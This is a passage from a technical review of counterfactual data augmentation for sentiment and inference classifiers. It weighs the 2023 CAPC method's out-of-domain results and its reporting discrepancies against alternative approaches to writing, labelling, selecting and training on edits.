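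These are the most encouraging results in the paper, because clothing reviews and tweets are quite unlike edited film-review sentences. The Yelp and Amazon test sets are also large (115,907 and 57,947 reviews), so their sampling error is negligible. The IMDb results are weaker evidence of generalisation because SST-2 also consists of film reviews and Polyjuice's training data included edited IMDb reviews.

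Extra data alone doesn't explain the gains. The invariant and trust rules added as many counterfactuals, but both slightly increased the error on all six datasets. The pairwise classifier trained on unrelated sentences also made every result worse, raising the Amazon error to 23.8%.

Selecting counterfactuals from a fixed pool (p-CAPC) was less reliable than generating new ones (s-CAPC). p-CAPC did not reduce the error on IMDb, while CAPC without active selection reduced it by two points. p-CAPC was also slightly worse than CAPC on Yelp, and s-CAPC did better than p-CAPC on every dataset. So the best out-of-domain results depend on fine-tuning the generator, which the paper describes less fully than any other step.

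The paper omits two important out-of-domain comparisons. It doesn't report results for the 100 human labels alone, so it is unclear whether they would produce most of the gain on other sources of text, as they did on the main test. It also doesn't report results for 1,000 human labels, so the claim that the method is comparable to full human labelling is directly supported only on held-out Polyjuice counterfactuals.

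The domain-trained model's reported error fell from 13.0% in the draft to 10.0% in the published paper on Yelp, and from 16.7% to 11.7% on Amazon. The other figures that both versions report for these datasets stayed the same. Balashankar and colleagues do not explain the change. With the published figures, s-CAPC comes close to the domain-trained model, whereas with the draft figures its error would be well below that model's.

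### Comparison with 2,000 human labels

Wu and colleagues had already measured the effect of Polyjuice counterfactuals that were all labelled by humans. They trained RoBERTa on 4,000 SST-2 sentences plus 2,000 of these counterfactuals, and compared it with a model trained on 6,000 ordinary SST-2 sentences. The training sets were the same size, which makes the comparison stricter than one against a model trained without added data. They averaged the results over three samples of the data, with four random seeds for each.

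The counterfactuals made no significant difference on IMDb, Yelp or Amazon book reviews, but they helped on tweets and edited reviews. The next table shows these accuracies as error rates (100 minus accuracy) beside the corresponding results from Balashankar and colleagues. It omits Amazon because the two papers use different product categories.

| Test set | No augmentation, Balashankar and colleagues | No counterfactuals, Wu and colleagues | CAPC, 100 human labels | Polyjuice, 2,000 human labels |
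|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 9.2% | 9.2% | 7.2% | 9.4% |
| Yelp | 15.7% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 9.9% |
| SemEval | 15.2% | 15.2% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| IMDb contrast set | 7.8% | 7.8% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| IMDb-CAD | 13.5% | 13.5% | 10.3% | 10.3% |

Seven pairs of error figures are identical across the papers, although the papers describe different training data for them. Four pairs are errors without augmentation, on IMDb, SemEval and the two edited sets, where one paper describes training on 4,000 original sentences and the other on 6,000. The other three are CAPC errors, on SemEval and the two edited sets, where one paper describes using 100 human labels and the other 2,000. Balashankar and colleagues do not comment on the matches.

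On Yelp, the error without counterfactuals is 15.7% in Balashankar and colleagues' paper but 10.0% in Wu and colleagues'. s-CAPC's 10.4% is therefore no better than what Wu and colleagues achieved with ordinary training data, and its 34% reduction in error partly reflects a weak starting point. The extra 2,000 sentences may explain part of the gap between the two starting points. The two groups may also have prepared the reviews differently, since Balashankar and colleagues describe the Yelp task as predicting ratings from 1 to 5 and don't explain how they converted these to positive and negative labels.

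Balashankar and colleagues tested question pairs only on held-out Polyjuice counterfactuals and original Quora data, with no out-of-domain test. Wu and colleagues did test on PAWS-QQP, a set of deliberately difficult question pairs that share most of their words. Adding 1,911 human-labelled counterfactuals to 20,000 question pairs raised accuracy there from 37.0% to only 38.7%. A large gain on Polyjuice counterfactuals may therefore carry over poorly to other difficult questions, even when people supply every label.

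The choice of edits also matters. In a pilot study, Wu and colleagues found that random counterfactuals might be no more useful than the same number of ordinary examples for question pairs and natural language inference. They then used Polyjuice to generate counterfactuals that targeted particular patterns, such as prepositions. For inference, 1,574 of these helped about as much as the same number of handwritten ones, and more on some tests. On one difficult test set, the targeted counterfactuals raised accuracy from 54.5% to 57.7%, while the handwritten ones raised it to 55.8%.

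### Evidence about spurious correlations

None of these experiments directly tests whether *f* stopped relying on a spurious feature, one that correlates with a label without making it correct. Kaushik and colleagues checked whether words such as "horror" still influenced a linear model after training on pairs. Balashankar and colleagues report no similar check, such as swapping the genre in a set of reviews and counting how often the prediction changes.

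The out-of-domain results provide indirect evidence that augmentation made *f* rely less on genre. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues point out that most consumer products have no film genre, while words such as "excellent" and "awful" express the same opinion about a coat as about a film. A classifier that relies less on genre and more on such words should therefore do better on clothing reviews, as *f* did after augmentation. But *f* would also have done better if it had instead learned to handle negations and qualifications, which are common in all kinds of review.

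## Choosing between this method and the alternatives

The 2023 method combines several choices that a practitioner can make separately: whether to use counterfactuals, who writes and labels them, which examples to select, and how to train on them. Studies of the alternatives use different tasks and test sets, so readers can compare scores only within a study.

### Whether to use counterfactuals at all

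A fair test compares counterfactuals with an equal number of ordinary examples. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) did this for natural language inference in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained one RoBERTa model on 8,300 ordinary examples from SNLI, a standard dataset for the task. They trained another on a set of the same size, made up of 1,700 originals and the edits that Kaushik and colleagues' crowd workers had made to them. The two models did about equally well on MNLI, an inference dataset with more varied sources. Both did better than a model trained on the 1,700 originals alone, so the edits helped, but no more than the same amount of ordinary data. One likely reason is that a minimal edit repeats most of its original. The edited set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in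 the ordinary set.

On one test, the model trained with edits did worse than the model trained on the 1,700 originals alone. This test adds "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair, which does not change the correct label.

Huang and colleagues saw no obvious value in paying crowd workers for counterfactual edits, assuming that an edit takes about as long as writing a new example. That assumption doesn't hold for machine-written edits, which a person only has to label. But Balashankar and colleagues' baseline has no added data, so their results don't show how much 1,000 additional ordinary sentences would have helped.

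Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why edits can backfire. Suppose a sentence describes a lady with two children who are eating pizza. It entails a second sentence, "The two children near the lady are eating something", and a crowd worker changes "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence to create a contradiction. Every other word now appears once with each label, so a simple classifier trained on this pair would use only the verb and would miss the contradiction if "two" were changed to "three". The edit removes the predictive value of "two", which is relevant here, in the same way that other edits remove the predictive value of "horror" for sentiment.

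They formalise this with a linear model. The label *y* is 1 or −1, and each feature equals *y* times a fixed mean, plus noise with variance 1. Some features are relevant, while others are spurious and are no longer related to the label at test time. An edit reverses the label and moves the features it changes to the other class's mean. The table applies the model to two relevant features, with means 0.5 and 0.87, and one spurious feature, with mean 1. The error is the mean squared difference from the output of an ideal model that ignores the spurious feature.

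| Training data | Weight on first relevant feature | Weight on second relevant feature | Weight on spurious feature | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No counterfactuals | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Edits change both relevant features | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Edits change only the first | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

Incomplete edits remove the second relevant feature along with the spurious one, and in this case they give a worse result than no augmentation. The first relevant feature carries a quarter of the relevant signal, measured by squared means. Joshi and He calculate that incomplete edits are harmful whenever this share is below about 77%, although their stated assumptions appear to give a threshold of 50%.

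Their experiments show the same pattern. They trained RoBERTa on 700 SNLI examples and 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with a model trained on 1,400 ordinary examples. Training on insertions raised accuracy on other insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%, but reduced accuracy on negations from 69.3% to 55.0%. Accuracy on MNLI rose when they added more edit types while keeping the number of examples fixed.

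They recommend having a model generate diverse edits and people label them, which is close to what Balashankar and colleagues do with eight edit types. Polyjuice also differs from the crowd workers because many of its edits keep the original label. In the linear model, if there is one edit per original and a share δ of the edits reverse the label, each unedited feature keeps a share 1 − δ of its correlation with the label. At δ = 0.5, a relevant word such as "two" and a spurious one such as "horror" both keep half their correlation if unedited. A general-purpose generator therefore reduces the risk of neglecting relevant features but removes less of the spurious correlation.

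Active selection only partly solves this problem, because BALD doesn't ensure that the selected edits cover every kind of change. The variety has to come from the generator.

### Who writes the edits

Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, compared edits from people, Polyjuice, ChatGPT and Flan-T5, an open language model. They trained RoBERTa to detect sexism and hate speech, using equal amounts of data for each source of edits, and tested it on several out-of-domain datasets. Human edits worked best for hate speech, with ChatGPT's close behind. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits worked best. Polyjuice and Flan-T5 did poorly on both tasks.

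The main problem was wrong labels. Sen and colleagues assumed that every edit had reversed the original's label, but when two of the researchers checked 600 machine edits, they found that 57% of those for sexism and 70% of those for hate speech had failed to do so. ChatGPT's failure rates were lower, at 14% and 42%. Polyjuice changed fewer than two words on average, compared with 12 to 15 for ChatGPT. One of Polyjuice's attempts to make a sexist sentence harmless was "I do not like female managers teachers".

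These results show how badly Polyjuice works without a labelling step, which the 2023 method provides.

Later work uses stronger models and allows larger changes. In *COBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a language model first breaks a text into triples of subject, predicate and object, such as "their burger", "feels" and "incredibly fresh". Several trained classifiers then vote on which words matter. Words that get most of the votes are treated as relevant to the label, and words that get only a few as possibly spurious. The language model changes the triples with relevant words to reverse the label, keeps those with possibly spurious words, and writes a new text from the result. The new wording can differ a lot from the original, which should reduce the repetition that Huang and colleagues found.

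On ordinary IMDb and SNLI test data, this method did better than crowd-written edits for three of four classifiers and slightly worse for the newest, ModernBERT. With BERT, its accuracy on IMDb was 95.4%, compared with 93.2% for crowd-written edits and 91.5% for no augmentation. The difference may reflect the number of edits as well as their quality, since the crowd workers revised only a small part of IMDb.

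Jin and colleagues also report that their method raised BERT's accuracy on crowd-edited film reviews from 52.3% to 87.2%. Much of that gain may come from a surprisingly low baseline, since Kaushik and colleagues' BERT reached 88.3% without any edited training data. Jin and colleagues did not extensively check the accuracy of the rewritten texts either, so it is unclear how many have the wrong label.

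Ravuru and Srivastava checked their edits more carefully. However, these edits are meant to keep the label, and they are used to test classifiers, not to train them. GPT-4o removes a suspect feature, a program confirms that the feature is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the label still holds. If an edit fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label. This is encouraging for label-preserving edits, but reversing a label may be harder.

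For a new project, a current language model is the obvious replacement for Polyjuice, since it can be prompted to make specific types of edits and produce fluent text. But none of these studies trained a pairwise classifier on such edits. If the edits change a dozen words instead of two, the comparison with the original may be less informative, and people would have to label a new set of examples to train *h*.

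### Who labels them

The main alternative to *h* is to prompt a large language model for the labels. This needs no training examples, and the same prompt can cover new kinds of edit. Many generation methods already include a similar check. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) reviews 66 studies and defines an edit as valid if a model assigns it the target label. But an edit can change a model's prediction without changing the correct label.

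The evidence on language models as judges is mixed. The judge models in *Truth or Twist?* were unreliable. Qwen3-32B did better in Ravuru and Srivastava's study, agreeing with the majority of human annotators on 80.3% of 1,350 inference examples. Those examples came from a dataset of cases on which people often disagree, so the model's accuracy on clearer cases is probably higher.

Using the same model to write and judge the counterfactuals adds a further risk, because it may repeat its own mistakes. *Leveraging Variation Theory in Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Optimized Active Learning* (Gebreegziabher, Ai and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o for both. On Yelp reviews, GPT-4o judged that 98% of the edits had the new label but only 45% had lost the old one. By the paper's definitions, an edit with the new label has also lost the old one, so the two figures can't describe the same set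 of edits. To reduce the risk of repeated mistakes, Ravuru and Srivastava used models from different families for writing and judging.

With 100 human labels, a practitioner can compare the prompted model with *h*. The prompted model can label all 100 examples, while *h* can train on 80 and label the other 20, repeating this with a different 20 each time until it has labelled every example. If a labeller is right 90% of the time, its measured accuracy on 100 examples has a standard error of 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a poor labeller. The prompt can include the original sentence and its label, as the input to *h* does. Testing the prompt without that label is also worthwhile, because the model might just repeat it.

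Neither labeller will always agree with people, because people don't always agree with each other. The two researchers who checked the machine edits for Sen and colleagues had agreement scores of 0.67 for sexism and 0.76 for hate speech, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

Another option, from De Raedt, Godin and colleagues (2022) in *Robustifying Sentiment Classification by Maximally Exploiting Few Counterfactuals*, avoids the labelling step. They had people write counterfactuals for 1% of the training data, then generated the rest as vectors in the classifier's internal representation of text, not as sentences. They trained on IMdb and tested on Amazon, SemEval and Yelp, where accuracy was 3% higher than with twice as much ordinary training data and 1.3% higher than with other counterfactual methods. This option is attractive when people can write a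 few good edits, but nobody can read a vector to check whether it represents a sensible sentence with the right label.

### Which examples to select

Balashankar and colleagues score edits that a machine has already written. *Counterfactual Active Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead describes a method, CounterAL, that selects unlabelled originals for people to label and write counterfactuals for. CounterAL favours sentences on which the classifier's predictions varied most over earlier training rounds. The idea is that a small edit should be enough to reverse the label of such a sentence. It then groups the top candidates by similarity and takes one from each group, which avoids the near-duplicates that BALD can select.

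Balashankar et al. tested this by simulation, using existing human-written counterfactuals as the annotators' answers. The table shows accuracy for sentiment classifiers trained on film reviews. "Entropy" selects the most uncertain examples, and BADGE combines uncertainty with variety. In the rows marked "then counterfactuals", people edit the examples only after selection has finished.

| Selection method | Film reviews | Tweets |
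|---|---|---|
| Random | 92.2% | 82.8% |
| Entropy | 93.3% | 72.9% |
| BADGE | 93.1% | 66.8% |
| Random, then counterfactuals | 91.3% | 82.9% |
| BADGE, then counterfactuals | 91.6% | 84.2% |
| CounterAL | 91.9% | 86.2% |

Without counterfactuals, the two uncertainty-based methods did slightly better than random selection on film reviews but much worse on tweets. Deng and colleagues suggest that these methods overfitted to examples with strong spurious correlations. Adding counterfactuals more than reversed BADGE's disadvantage on tweets, but made almost no difference when examples were selected at random. Active selection and counterfactuals therefore seem to work best together, which supports the general design of the 2023 method, though not its particular score.

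The choice of examples mattered even when every example came with a counterfactual. Training on the 300 pairs with the most variable predictions gave 50.6% out-of-domain accuracy on a difficult inference dataset, compared with 34.6% for the 300 least variable. The least variable pairs gave slightly higher in-domain accuracy, so someone who checked only that measure would have chosen the pairs that generalized worse.

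Writing counterfactuals by hand may be quick enough for short texts. In a small study, annotators took 54 seconds on average to label a tweet and 48 seconds to write a counterfactual for it. Kaushik's workers took far longer with film reviews.

Gebreegziabher and colleagues studied training classifiers with very few labels. Their system finds word patterns shared by labelled examples of a category, then has GPT-4o write sentences that keep the pattern but belong to another category. They compared this with random, uncertainty-based and other methods of selecting examples on three datasets. They measured macro F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and gives every category equal weight. On Yelp, BERT scored 0.38 with 10 human-labelled examples plus the generated sentences, compared with 0.16 with 10 randomly chosen examples alone.

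The advantage faded after about 70 labels. At 170 labels, the Yelp scores were 0.53 and 0.51. On a dataset of emotions in tweets, the method scored 0.56, while ALPS, a selection method designed for starting with few labels, scored 0.75. Gebreegziabher and colleagues suggest that the generated sentences begin to repeat patterns the model has already learned. Their method also trained on more sentences than the others for the same number of human labels, so its early lead reflects the extra data more than better selection.

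A cautious approach with the 2023 method is to choose the first batch for variety, choose later batches by uncertainty, and keep a randomly selected set of the same size for comparison.

### How to train on the pairs

The most direct response to the 2023 paper is *PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which addresses the last step, training the classifier. Qiu, Wang and colleagues cite the 2023 paper as an example of the simple approach of training on counterfactuals with cross-entropy alone. They argue that this loss worsens the classifier's neglect of unedited words.

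Their argument uses a classifier with one weight for the edited feature and one for everything the two texts share. Let *p* be the predicted probability that the original, a positive example, is positive, and let *q* be the same probability for its counterfactual, a negative example. The gradient of the loss for the shared weight is proportional to *p* + *q* − 1. If *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2, this gradient is zero because the original pushes the weight up as much as the counterfactual pushes it down. The weight on the edited feature still changes because increasing it improves both predictions, so training concentrates on the edited words.

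PairCFR adds a contrastive loss, which brings the internal representations of texts with the same label closer together and moves those with different labels apart. Each batch contains an original, its counterfactual and other texts. The other texts differ from the original in much more than the edited words, so the model also needs the rest of the sentence to separate them. Batch size matters because the edit has less influence in a larger batch.

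The next table shows average out-of-domain accuracy for RoBERTa trained on Kaushik and colleagues' human edits, or on the same amount of data without counterfactuals. CouCL is an earlier contrastive method that uses only original examples.

| Training | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| No counterfactuals, cross-entropy | 87.14% | 64.65% |
| No counterfactuals, CouCL | 89.50% | 65.37% |
| Counterfactuals, cross-entropy | 87.65% | 63.82% |
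| Counterfactuals, cross-entropy, paired batches | 87.84% | 65.96% |
| Counterfactuals, PairCFR | 89.87% | 66.78% |

With cross-entropy alone, counterfactuals helped slightly on sentiment and hurt on inference, as Huang and colleagues' results would suggest. PairCFR did better on both tasks. But CouCL came within 0.4 points of PairCFR on sentiment without any counterfactuals, so most of PairCFR's gain there seems to come from the contrastive loss. The counterfactuals added more on inference. In a separate test with the T5 language model, 8,300 examples with counterfactuals gave 64.5% out-of-domain accuracy, compared with 61.2% for 20,000 ordinary examples.

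The loss would be fairly easy to add to the 2023 method. It groups texts by label, so a counterfactual that keeps its original's label would move towards the original instead of away from it. The last training step fine-tunes *f* on counterfactuals alone, so it would have to include the original sentences too. Wrong labels are the main concern, because each one would push a text away from those it should resemble. Qiu and colleagues tested only human-written counterfactuals and say their method still needs adapting to noisier machine-written ones, so it would be sensible to check how accurate *h*'s labels are first.
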